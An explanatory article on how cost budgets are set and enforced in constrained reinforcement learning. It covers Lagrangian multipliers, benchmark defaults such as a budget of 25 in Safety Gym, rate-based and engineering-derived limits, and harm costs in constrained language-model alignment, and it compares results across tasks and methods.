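# Choosing Cost Budgets in Constrained Policy Optimization, and What Goes Wrong at Zero

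## What is a cost budget, and how does training enforce it?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. An episode is one complete run, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return.

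Designers often want an agent to meet requirements besides succeeding at its task, such as keeping clear of people or sparing its motors. Constrained reinforcement learning handles such a requirement by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. The simplest kind, an indicator cost, is 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The designer picks a number d, the cost budget (also called a cost limit or threshold), and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays at or below d. The expected cost is the sum of costs over an episode, averaged over the episodes the policy produces.

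The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. In symbols:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ].

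Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over episodes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards and costs less weight. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a cost now, while at γ = 1 there is no discounting. An agent that does something unsafe on every step of a 1,000-step episode accumulates a discounted cost of at most 100 at γ = 0.99, but an undiscounted cost of 1,000, so the same budget d is stricter without discounting. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) uses undiscounted sums over 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

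### A delivery robot with three options

Suppose a delivery robot does one of three things in each episode, and its cost is the number of steps on which it comes too close to a pedestrian. It can wait at the depot, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. It can take the long route around a busy square, for a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 0.1. Or it can take the shortcut across the square, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 2. The robot can also choose among the three at random, with any probabilities.

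With no budget it should always take the shortcut. Now set d = 1. The shortcut alone overspends, and the long route alone leaves 0.9 of the budget unused, so the best policy mixes them. If p is the probability of the shortcut, expected cost is 0.1 + 1.9p, which reaches 1 at p ≈ 0.47, and the return is 6 + 4p ≈ 7.9. Tighten the budget to d = 0.05 and even the long route costs too much to take every time. The robot takes it in half of the episodes and waits in the other half, for a return of 3. (Spending the same 0.05 on occasional shortcuts would earn 0.25.)

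Random choice helps here because a robot that had to commit to one option would get only 6 under the first budget and 0 under the second. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a two-state problem where random choice also helps, and adds that requiring a deterministic policy can, at worst, lose the whole difference between the best policy and the worst.

### How the multiplier enforces the budget

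Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number and have no slot for a limit. Lagrangian methods get around this by folding the cost into the objective with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The bracket is the overspend, positive when the policy is over budget and negative when it is under. The multiplier converts overspend into units of reward. As long as λ holds still, the term λd is a constant that no policy can change, so maximizing L amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a penalized reward, r − λc, at every step. This is why the approach attaches to almost any existing algorithm. For the robot, the penalized scores look like this:

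| Option | Reward | Expected cost | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5 | −4 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 8 | −10 | −190 |

At λ = 1 the shortcut scores best, at λ = 10 the long route does, and at λ = 100 the robot stays at home.

The other half of the method sets λ. Training measures the current policy's expected cost and applies the dual update:

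λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)).

When the policy's cost exceeds the budget, λ rises in proportion to the excess, so the next policy is penalized more for each unit of cost. When the cost is under budget, λ falls and reward counts for more again. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The max keeps λ from dropping below zero, where the objective would reward the agent for causing harm. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives this exact rule for PPO-Lagrangian, the field's standard baseline, which adds a learned multiplier to the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. Implementations usually train two predictors alongside the policy, one for future reward and one for future cost, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reward critic and the cost critic.

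Suppose the robot starts at λ = 0 with d = 1 and η = 0.5, and finds the best policy for each λ before the next update. It takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget by 1, so λ rises to 0.5. It keeps taking the shortcut at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and λ rises by 0.5 each time. At 2.5 the long route finally scores better. The robot switches and comes in 0.9 under budget, so λ drops to 2.05, where the shortcut scores better again. After that, λ hovers around 2.1 while the policy switches back and forth. Over many updates the robot takes the shortcut about 47% of the time, which is the right mixture, although no single policy it uses is the right one. Real policies change gradually and can settle on a mixture, but the plain update is known to oscillate. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this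 to the way the multiplier accumulates past violations.

The assumption that the policy keeps up with λ also matters in theory. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) updates the policy on a faster timescale than the multiplier and proves that such a scheme converges to a policy within budget. The proof also assumes that every local minimum of the cost meets the budget, which is a strong assumption when d is very small.

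In practice, the mechanism holds cost down. Across the 18 environments that Ray and colleagues tested, PPO-Lagrangian had, on average, 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's excess over the budget and 24% of its return. Some of that lost return is due to caution and some is probably due to poor optimization, but the two can't be separated using the averages. According to OmniSafe, tuning is delicate because a starting multiplier or step size that is too large can leave the agent with little reward, and one that is too small can leave it over budget.

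### The price of one unit of budget

The return–cost frontier plots the best attainable return against the allowed expected cost. For the robot, it rises steeply from a return of 0 at zero cost to 6 at a cost of 0.1, a slope of 6/0.1 = 60. It then rises more gently to 10 at a cost of 2, a slope of 4/1.9 ≈ 2.1, which is the value λ hovered around in the training run above. After that the frontier is flat, because the robot already takes the shortcut every time and a larger budget can't increase its return.

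Under suitable conditions, the multiplier that solves the constrained problem equals the frontier's slope at d, which is the extra return per unit of added budget. At d = 1, raising the budget by 0.1 gains the robot about 0.21. At d = 0.05, the multiplier is 60, and raising the budget by only 0.01 gains 0.6. Economists call such multipliers shadow prices, and *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explains the idea with a firm that makes several goods. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives an interpretation that also holds for larger changes. A large multiplier means that tightening the constraint will greatly reduce the return, and a small one means that loosening it will not add much.

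The main condition is strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which applies the same set-up to language models with harmfulness as the cost, defines it as the existence of a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. The robot meets this condition at d = 0.05 because waiting has zero cost. At d = 0 it would not, and the multiplier can then fail to work as intended. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that with strict feasibility and bounded rewards, the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals the best value of the constrained one. For the robot at d = 1 and λ ≈ 2.105, the long route and the shortcut both have a penalized score of 5.79. Adding back λd gives 7.89, which matches the return of the best mixture.

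Their proof relies on mixing policies. An agent that chooses randomly between two policies can achieve any combination of return and cost on the straight line between theirs, so the frontier never falls below that line. It follows that the multiplier never falls as the budget tightens, though it can jump. The robot's multiplier is 2.1 for every budget between 2 and 0.1, then rises to 60 when d drops below 0.1, because taking fewer shortcuts can no longer reduce cost enough and the robot has to start giving up deliveries. Exactly at d = 0.1, any multiplier from 2.1 to 60 works. Halving the budget from 1 to 0.5 loses about 1.05 of return, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 loses 3.

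Trained agents have frontiers too. Spoor and colleagues traced them for eight simulated tasks by training agents at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The slope changed from task to task and along a single task's curve. A sweep over that range would miss the steep part of the robot's frontier, because waiting becomes worthwhile only at multipliers above 60.

Under the dual update, the multiplier λ stops changing only when expected cost equals d, or when λ is zero and expected cost is no higher than d. This condition is complementary slackness, λ(J_C − d) = 0. So if training settles with λ above zero, the agent's expected cost equals the full budget. When cost and reward conflict, d is better read as the amount of cost the designer is asking for than as a limit the agent will usually stay well under.

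### Why set a budget and not a penalty?

A designer could skip the dual update and set a fixed penalty on cost by hand. Ray and colleagues gave the standard argument against this. Their first objection is that nobody can tell which penalty corresponds to which level of safety before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing.

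In the robot example, any penalty weight below 2.1 gives an expected cost of 2, any weight between 2.1 and 60 gives 0.1, and any weight above 60 gives a parked robot. Raising the weight from 3 to 50 therefore changes nothing, and no weight reliably gives an average cost of 1. At exactly 2.1, the two routes tie, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that exceed the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same point in general: even the optimal multiplier, once frozen, leaves many equally good policies, most of which may be wrong. Lagrangian methods have this problem too, because their multiplier is a penalty weight that changes. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) address it by giving the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and continuing the dual update while the agent acts,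 so that alternating between behaviors produces the right mixture.

Experiments mostly support the complaint. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to keep average motor torque under 25%. A fixed penalty of 0.1 left the humanoid over the limit at 28.5%, while the same penalty cut the torque of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, to 13.9% and left it with a reward of about zero. With their adaptive multiplier, the humanoid used 24.3% torque, and the half-cheetah earned a reward of 1,547 but went slightly over the limit at 26.7%. The walker was an exception. With no penalty, it used 24.6% torque and earned 3,364, so it was already within budget and the ideal multiplier was zero, yet the adaptive method ended at 25.2% torque and a reward of 592.

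Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found a cleaner contrast outside reinforcement learning. They required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to reach 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. They concede that a finer search might well have found a working penalty, but each trial requires a full training run. They also argue that budgets help with accountability, because raising a budget visibly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

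Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed trade-off does nothing about safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. They are right, but a budget with a dual update doesn't solve this problem either. The delivery robot took the shortcut under each of its first five multipliers, and λ rose only because the robot kept taking it.

Ramirez and colleagues' last argument is that safety requirements tend to saturate: past some point, lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A fixed penalty applies the same rate to every unit of cost, harmless or dangerous. A budget marks the saturation point explicitly, and once cost stays below it, the multiplier falls to zero. This is a good argument when a saturation point exists and someone knows roughly where it is. When less cost is always better, with no natural threshold, Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend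 a penalty.

Budgets are also used for purposes other than safety. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) uses them to specify how video-game characters should behave, because stating limits takes less trial and error than engineering a reward. In every such application, the designer replaces a hard-to-interpret weight with a number that has units, such as unsafe steps per episode. The designer must still choose that number, even in Ray and colleagues' benchmark suite, Safety Gym, which provides the cost functions but not the threshold.

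## How do researchers and engineers choose the number?

A budget may come from a safety analysis, an earlier paper or trial and error. The dual update works the same way in each case, but the source affects what it means for an agent to stay within the budget. One rough test is whether the designer could have chosen the number before training any agent and would keep it if a better training algorithm came along. If a limit on how often a robot passes close to pedestrians reflects what they will tolerate, it shouldn't change because the robot has learned to drive faster. Researchers can have good reasons to pick a budget that fails this test, chiefly to make algorithms easy to compare. The field's most familiar default seems to be a budget of that kind.

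### The default of 25

Safety Gym leaves the threshold to the designer. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues used d = 25 for every constrained agent, across three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. They give no reason for choosing this budget, which allows unsafe steps 2.5% of the time.

The gap is more noticeable because they, like Ramirez and colleagues, describe the threshold as a saturation point. By that standard, a robot with 25 unsafe steps per episode should be about as safe as one with 5. That is hard to believe of Safety Gym's hazards, which include danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The experiments also combine all of these into a single indicator cost, so a step inside a danger zone counts the same as a step touching a moving object. To derive an acceptable total, someone would first have to decide how bad each kind of contact is.

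The number is easier to justify as a benchmark setting. Ray and colleagues wanted tasks in which safety and reward conflict, and a limit well below what an unconstrained agent incurs forces every algorithm to trade one against the other. They also needed a threshold for ranking agents, because their rules place any agent over budget below any agent within it. A robot that completes its task with 26 unsafe steps therefore ranks below one that never moves. The rankings depend heavily on this number, although nobody has defended it.

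Later benchmarks kept the cost limit of 25. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym with more robots and tasks and released a library of 16 algorithms. They list a limit of 25 for every constrained algorithm, and their notes on the settings discuss the multiplier's starting value and step size but not the limit. The limit is the same for new tasks that restrict a robot's speed instead of its contact with obstacles, and for those that split one robot's body among several cooperating agents. The benchmark results in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page for a separate library, also use 25 throughout, and the page gives no reason for it.

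The likeliest motive is comparability. Ji and colleagues checked their code against older implementations on ten tasks, which only works if everyone uses the same limit. But a shared limit is not equally strict everywhere. Their unconstrained PPO agents had costs ranging from about 33 to 960 per episode, so 25 is a mild request in some tasks and a drastic one in others. Four of their tasks show the spread:

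| Task | Cost of unconstrained PPO | 25 as a share of that cost | Cost of PPO-Lagrangian | Return of PPO-Lagrangian, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot pushes a box | 32.7 | 76% | 0 | 9% |
| Simple robot drives to goals | 48.2 | 52% | 37.6 | 47% |
| Car presses buttons | 398.8 | 6% | 11.9 | 1% |
| Humanoid runs under a speed limit | 959.8 | 3% | 19.0 | 72% |

The humanoid had to cut its cost by 97% and still kept most of its return, presumably because running more slowly is a simple change. The four-legged robot had to cut its cost by only a quarter but lost nearly all of its return. It also finished with a cost of zero, leaving all 25 permitted unsafe steps unused, so the limit probably didn't hold it back. Poor training is a better explanation. Ray and colleagues also had trouble training this robot, whose average return under PPO-Lagrangian was about zero. A low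 score at d = 25 therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the budget was strict, the task was hard or the training run failed.

### A share of what an unconstrained agent does

A designer can adapt the budget to each task by first measuring the costs an agent incurs without one. Zhang, Vuong and Ross did this in 2020 when they tested FOCOPS, an algorithm that computes an improved policy under the constraint and then projects it onto the policies its neural network can represent. According to Roy and colleagues, Zhang's team first trained an unconstrained PPO agent on each simulated robot to estimate the typical range of costs, then ran FOCOPS at thresholds chosen to suit that range.

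Setting the budget as a fraction of the unconstrained agent's cost is a sensible way to design an experiment. If the budget is half that cost, for example, the unconstrained agent is certain to exceed it, so meeting the constraint requires a different policy. The researcher also doesn't have to guess the scale of an unfamiliar cost. There is no guarantee that any policy can meet the budget, but a moderate fraction makes an impossible budget less likely.

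Setting the budget as a share of the unconstrained policy's cost is backwards as a safety requirement, because the rule permits more danger when the unconstrained policy is more dangerous. The delivery robot's unconstrained policy takes the shortcut and has an expected cost of 2, so a half-share rule gives a budget of 1. If the square were ten times as crowded and the shortcut had an expected cost of 20, the same rule would give a budget of 10.

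The result also depends on which unconstrained agent the researcher trains. OmniSafe reports costs for four standard algorithms, trained without constraints for 10 million steps, on the task in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. TRPO, a relative of PPO, had an average cost of 46, PPO 56, natural policy gradient 58 and plain policy gradient 201. Halving these gives budgets of 23, 28, 29 and 101 for the same task. PPO's cost also had a standard deviation of 36, so rerunning a single algorithm could change the budget substantially.

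The first run also requires an agent that pursues reward with no regard for safety. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real street it could cause the very harm the budget is meant to limit.

### A rate the designer can state

Roy and colleagues wanted budgets that a game designer could write down without a trial run. Their solution was to use only indicator costs and to state each budget as a frequency. For a discounted cost, this takes a short derivation. Let

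Z = Σ γᵗ

be the sum of the discount weights over an episode. Dividing each weight by Z gives weights that add up to 1, so J_C(π)/Z is a weighted average of the cost over the steps the agent takes. An indicator cost is always 0 or 1, and the average of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1. Dividing both sides of J_C(π) ≤ d by Z therefore gives

Pr(the behavior occurs on a given step) ≤ d / Z.

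Without discounting, Z is the number of steps, so Safety Gym's budget of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes 2.5%. With discounting, the raw budget d is much harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues used two game-like environments, a small Arena with γ = 0.9 and a large OpenWorld with γ = 0.99. In long episodes, Z is about 10 in the Arena and about 100 in OpenWorld, so a raw budget of 0.1 would allow the behavior on 1% of steps in the first but only 0.1% in the second. Roy and colleagues set these same two percentages as their limits on standing in lava.

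In practice, researchers and engineers skip the conversion. The dual update compares the stated rate with the unweighted average cost per step over a recent batch, so early and late steps count equally.

Their Arena agent had to reach a goal under five such limits. It could spend at most 1% of steps in lava, 1% above a speed limit, 1% below a minimum energy level, 40% off the ground and 10% looking away from a marker. The last limit was originally a requirement to look at the marker at least 90% of the time. With an indicator cost, the designer can convert a minimum on a behavior into a maximum on its absence by swapping the 0s and 1s.

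To show how much work this saves, Roy and colleagues also tried to get the same behavior with fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each requirement. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still navigated well. When they added the energy requirement, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three and navigated well. With stated rates and a learned multiplier, the agent could navigate while meeting any one of the five limits.

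When Roy and colleagues imposed all five limits together, the agent met every one but failed to reach its goal. Each limit looks reasonable by itself, so a designer could not easily tell from the list that the combination would be so demanding. They solved this by adding a requirement that the agent reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, and by letting that requirement's multiplier also increase the weight on the main reward. In OpenWorld they required only 80%. They don't explain the lower figure, but 99% may have been unachievable in a much larger map. If so, they set the requirement to fit what the agent could do.

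Rates pass the earlier test better than the previous two methods. "Out of the lava 99% of the time" means the same thing before and after training, and a better algorithm is no reason to revise it. A rate makes the requirement easy to state, but someone still has to justify the 99%.

Rates per step also suit harms that last, such as speeding or standing in lava, better than events such as collisions, which may be over in one step. One collision in a 1,000-step episode is a rate of 0.1%, and a controller that makes decisions twice as often would cut that to 0.05% without preventing any collisions. For one-off events, a designer would do better to start with an acceptable number per hour or per trip and convert it to a budget per episode.

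### Limits from physics and engineering

Some costs have units and a natural ceiling. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) treats the electrical power that a vehicle's thrusters draw, in watts, as the cost and limits its average over an episode. The simulation calculates this power from the thrust, using a formula fitted to the manufacturer's data.

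A mission planner could derive such a budget with simple arithmetic. If the battery can spare 3,000 watt-hours for propulsion and the mission lasts two hours, the thrusters can average 1,500 watts. Unlike most safety costs, energy use simply adds up to a total that drains the battery. A limit on the average is therefore the right form here, since the vehicle can use a burst of power early if it uses less later.

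Wang and colleagues present the budget as something the operator declares, but they neither derive one from a battery or a mission nor report the values they used. Across three vehicles and four tasks, their constrained agents drew between 751 and 1,746 watts. That range is too wide for all the agents to have used up the same budget, so either the budgets differed or some agents stayed well below theirs. Readers can see that the agents saved power, but can't check whether they met their limits without knowing the budgets.

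Power fell by 14% to 65% compared with agents trained on the task alone, usually with little loss in performance. A vehicle that can both fly and dive used 834 watts instead of 2,378 to follow a spiral path, and its success rate rose from 99% to 100%. The exception was holding a fixed position, where the same vehicle's power fell from 1,908 to 751 watts and its success rate fell from 71% to 56%. A planner who needs the longer dive might accept that trade, but if the 751 watts wasn't based on a particular mission, there is no way to tell whether the trade was worth making.

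In that task, a policy trained with a fixed bonus for gentle commands used more power (2,029 watts) and succeeded less often (18%) than one trained with a budget. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for budgets over fixed weights. The comparison is weakened by a difference in what was measured, since the bonus depended on the size of the commands while the budget applied to measured power. A fixed penalty on watts would have been a fairer comparison.

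Power grids have stricter engineering limits, such as the maximum load on each transmission line. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of five grid-operation tasks. In most of them, the limits enter through the cost function, so an agent incurs cost when it overloads a line or lets a voltage leave its permitted range. The line's rating determines what counts as a violation but not how much violation to tolerate, which is set by the budget.

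In one task, an agent schedules 54 generators over a day in half-hour steps. Ordinary PPO ran the network for £1.58 million a day, with a line-overload rate of 36% and a shortfall in reserve capacity 7% of the time. PPO-Lagrangian eliminated the reserve shortfalls and cut the overload rate to 6%, at £3.50 million a day. Keeping every generator running would have cost £4.34 million. Pan and colleagues then tested the trained agents with every line's rating reduced to 85%, which tightened the definition of an overload. PPO-Lagrangian's overload rate rose to 16%, although the budget had not changed.

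An engineering limit can set the budget d directly, as a battery's capacity can, or it can define the cost function, as a line rating does. If the line rating is meant to hold at all times, d is zero, which is the hardest value for a multiplier to enforce.

### Learned costs and tuning by eye

The choice is harder still for language models because harmfulness has no natural unit. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method by Dai and colleagues, applies constrained training to a language model, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. Both scores come from models trained on human judgments. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the same set-up and spells out its assumptions.

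Annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the more harmful one. The standard assumption is that they pick response A over response B with probability σ(c(A) − c(B)), where c is the cost and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the costs, adding 5 to the cost of every response would leave it unchanged. The comparisons can therefore be used to rank responses by harm but not to locate zero on the cost scale, and a budget is meaningless without a fixed zero.

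Following Dai and colleagues, Du and colleagues also have annotators label single responses as safe or unsafe, which fixes the zero point of the cost scale. They assume that a response with cost c is labeled unsafe with probability σ(c), so a cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of an "unsafe" label. A cost of 2 corresponds to 88%, −2 to 12% and −4.6 to about 1%. Moving the budget away from zero has the same effect as adding an offset to every cost, so a designer who finds 50% too lenient can set a negative budget.

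Du and colleagues set the threshold to 0 in their theory "for simplicity". These costs can be negative, so a budget of 0 is different from a budget of zero unsafe steps. A model that refuses harmful requests can have a cost well below 0, so strict feasibility is a reasonable assumption.

The number is still difficult to interpret, because the constraint applies to the average cost and σ is nonlinear. Suppose nine in ten responses have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 9. The average is 0, and annotators would label about 34% of responses unsafe. If the signs are reversed, the average is still 0, but annotators would label about 66% unsafe. Du and colleagues begin with the stronger requirement that every response have a cost of at most 0, but replace it with a limit on the average because neural networks are hard to train under a separate limit for every possible response.

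In their experiments, Du and colleagues rely more on tuning than on a stated requirement. Their method builds on DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One version drops the budget and fixes the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which amounts to choosing a penalty by hand. Another starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adjusts the multiplier according to measured cost. The researchers compare the results by average helpfulness and harmlessness, and also test different cost thresholds.

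Picking a threshold from such a comparison means choosing a point on the return–cost frontier. That can be reasonable where harm has no saturation point, but the resulting number is not independent evidence for the choice. The threshold is also tied to the model that scores cost. Du and colleagues' adaptive version measures cost with one learned model during training and a different one in the main evaluation, so a threshold tuned on the first may not carry over to the second.

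A designer could use the safe-or-unsafe labels to return to a requirement people can discuss. Each response that annotators label unsafe would get a cost of 1 and the rest 0, and the designer would limit the average to, say, 1%. This is Roy and colleagues' method applied to responses instead of steps. However, it treats a mildly unsafe answer and a catastrophic one as equally bad, a problem the learned cost was meant to avoid.

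## How much do the results depend on the budget?

Cutting a budget from 25 unsafe steps per episode to 10 removes most of an agent's return in some Safety-Gymnasium tasks and none of it in others. The difference comes from the slope of the return–cost frontier at the budget, with a steeper slope making the budget stricter. A designer can't tell how strict a budget is from the number alone, and measuring the slope takes many training runs.

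### Eight measured frontiers

Spoor and colleagues did those runs on eight tasks. In the four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a simple robot moves around a flat arena while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, simulated runners (Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant) move forward as fast as they can and incur a cost when they break a speed limit.

For each task, they trained PPO at the 25 fixed multipliers, with 10 random seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training to get one point per multiplier, and the measured frontier is a smoothed curve through the 25 points. They also rescaled the training signals so that a multiplier of 1 weights reward and cost equally in every task.

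They then trained agents to meet budgets of 10 and 25 for each navigation task, and 25 and 400 for each of the runners. For each budget, they used the best fixed multiplier from the sweep, the plain dual update, and a modified update called PID. That makes 31 settings per task and 2,480 runs in all, which took about 57,000 hours of processor-core time. The computing time needed is probably one reason why so many papers test a single budget.

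The frontiers have different shapes, and Spoor and colleagues single out three:

- **Circle** is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that.
- **Button** has roughly the same slope throughout, so each unsafe step is worth about as much as the last.
- **Hopper** is steep below 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300.

Hopper's measured curve gets steep a second time as the budget grows, but the frontier for an agent that can mix policies at random never gets steeper. The curve must therefore partly reflect the smoothing or how well PPO happened to train at each multiplier, not just the task.

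### The same cut in different tasks

The agents that Spoor and colleagues trained with the plain dual update, which is ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, give a more direct comparison:

| Task | Change in budget | Return at the looser budget | Return at the tighter budget | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25 to 10 | 22.8 | 6.6 | −71% |
| Button | 25 to 10 | 5.6 | 0.5 | −92% |
| Push | 25 to 10 | 4.4 | 0.6 | −87% |
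| Circle | 25 to 10 | 41.8 | 42.4 | +2% |
| Hopper | 400 to 25 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 0% |
| Walker | 400 to 25 | 3,400 | 3,128 | −8% |
| HalfCheetah | 400 to 25 | 2,940 | 2,746 | −7% |
| Ant | 400 to 25 | 2,727 | 3,387 | +24% |

The Circle agents did respond to the tighter budget. They halved their cost, from 19.9 to 9.6, and lost no return.

That is hard to reconcile with a frontier that is steep below 20. Under all three methods, Circle agents with costs between about 4 and 10 still earned 41 to 45, so any steep stretch probably starts well below 20. The sweep was also a poor guide for choosing the multiplier, since the one that Spoor and colleagues picked to give a cost of 25 gave 4.75. The trained agents' results are better evidence than the curve where the two differ.

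Measured by the share of return lost, the speed-limit tasks are less restrictive than the navigation tasks. Cutting the budget sixteenfold reduced the runners' return by at most 8%. Spoor and colleagues also describe the speed-limit tasks as the more restrictive ones, because their frontiers are generally steeper, which they attribute to differences in scale. But slope is measured in return per unit of cost, and the runners' returns are in the thousands while the navigation robots' are in the tens. Slope is a good measure of strictness within a task, but comparing tasks requires a common scale.

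The result for Ant can't be a real benefit of tightening the budget. Every policy within a budget of 25 is also within a budget of 400, so the best policy at 400 must be at least as good. Returns at 400 had a standard deviation of 1,055 across seeds, which suggests that some of those runs trained badly. Small changes elsewhere in the table may also come from bad training runs, but the collapses in Goal, Button and Push are too large to explain this way.

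Goal also shows a steep trade-off between cost and return with a different algorithm and simulator. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained agents with CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at every policy update. When they added a safety margin to the budget of 25, the average cost fell from 27.1 to 13.9 and the return fell from 14.6 to 7.6. A car-like robot on the same task also halved its cost, but lost only about a quarter of its return.

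Their results also show that the frontier depends on the training set-up as well as the task. With 2,000 simulated copies of the Goal task running in parallel, CPO without the margin earned a reward of 14.6 at a cost of 27.1. With 8,000 copies, which quadrupled the data per update, it earned 21.2 at a cost of 27.0.

Other papers have used a budget of 25 on every task, and their returns vary widely between tasks. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 methods on nine tasks. The car-like robot's return was mostly above 20 when it drove to goals but close to zero when it pressed buttons. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported returns between −1.6 and 0.8 for two other algorithms on the car-and-buttons task, even after 3 million steps, compared with about 18 when the simple robot drove to goals.

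In the results of Ji and colleagues described earlier, an unconstrained agent on a car-and-buttons task earned roughly a hundred times the return of PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's return is therefore low because it hasn't learned to press the buttons with so few unsafe steps, not because the robot can't press them.

### Does the best method stay the best?

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced the PID update in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They observed that the plain dual update works like integral control. To damp its oscillations, PID adds one term proportional to the amount by which cost currently exceeds the budget and another that responds when cost is rising. Spoor and colleagues set the second of these terms to zero, which they say is common in practice.

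They call a method the best if it has the highest average return among those whose average cost is within the budget. By this rule, the winners are:

| Task | Best at the tighter budget | Best at the looser budget |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Fixed multiplier | PID |
| Goal | Plain update | None within budget |
| Button | Plain update | PID |
| Push | Plain update | PID |
| Hopper | Plain update | PID |
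| Walker | Plain update | Plain update |
| HalfCheetah | PID | Fixed multiplier |
| Ant | PID | Plain update |

Only Walker has the same winner at both budgets. A researcher who tested navigation only at a budget of 10 would mostly recommend the plain update, and one who tested it only at 25 would mostly recommend PID.

Some of these reversals rest on small differences, however, because the rule applies a sharp cutoff to noisy averages. In Button at 25, the plain update had the higher return (5.6 against 5.4) but lost because its average cost was 26.7. In Goal at 25, it was disqualified for a cost of 25.5. In Hopper at 400, the winner led by 31 points of return, with standard deviations of 141 and 160. Repeating the study with new seeds could easily change several entries.

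The evidence on how closely the methods kept to their budgets is firmer. Over the 16 combinations of task and budget, the plain update exceeded the budget four times, never by more than 3. The fixed multiplier and PID each exceeded it seven times, sometimes by much more, even though Spoor and colleagues had chosen the fixed multiplier from 250 training runs per task. *HASARD* (2025), which presents a benchmark for agents that learn from images, also tested fixed cost weights, ranging from 0.1 to 2. They produced a wide range of trade-offs, but the paper concludes that the method can't satisfy a given budget.

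PID missed its budget by the most in Goal at a budget of 10, with a cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3. Its results at a budget of 25 were similar (30.8 and 24.7), so the change in budget barely affected it. PID may have adjusted the multiplier too slowly. With the step size that Spoor and colleagues used, exceeding the budget by 17 adds about 0.0017 to the multiplier per update. If the multiplier updates once per 20,000 steps, it rises by about 3 over the whole run, while the best fixed multiplier for this budget was 4.67.

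Spoor and colleagues tested only this one PID setting, which they list as a limitation, and it looks like a serious one. Belouadah and colleagues used the same software library and the same budget of 25 on a Goal task with the same robot. Their result for the plain update was similar (21.8 against 22.8), but their PID agents earned only 6.4, compared with 24.7 for Spoor and colleagues. A comparison between the plain and PID updates therefore depends on tuning at least as much as on the budget.

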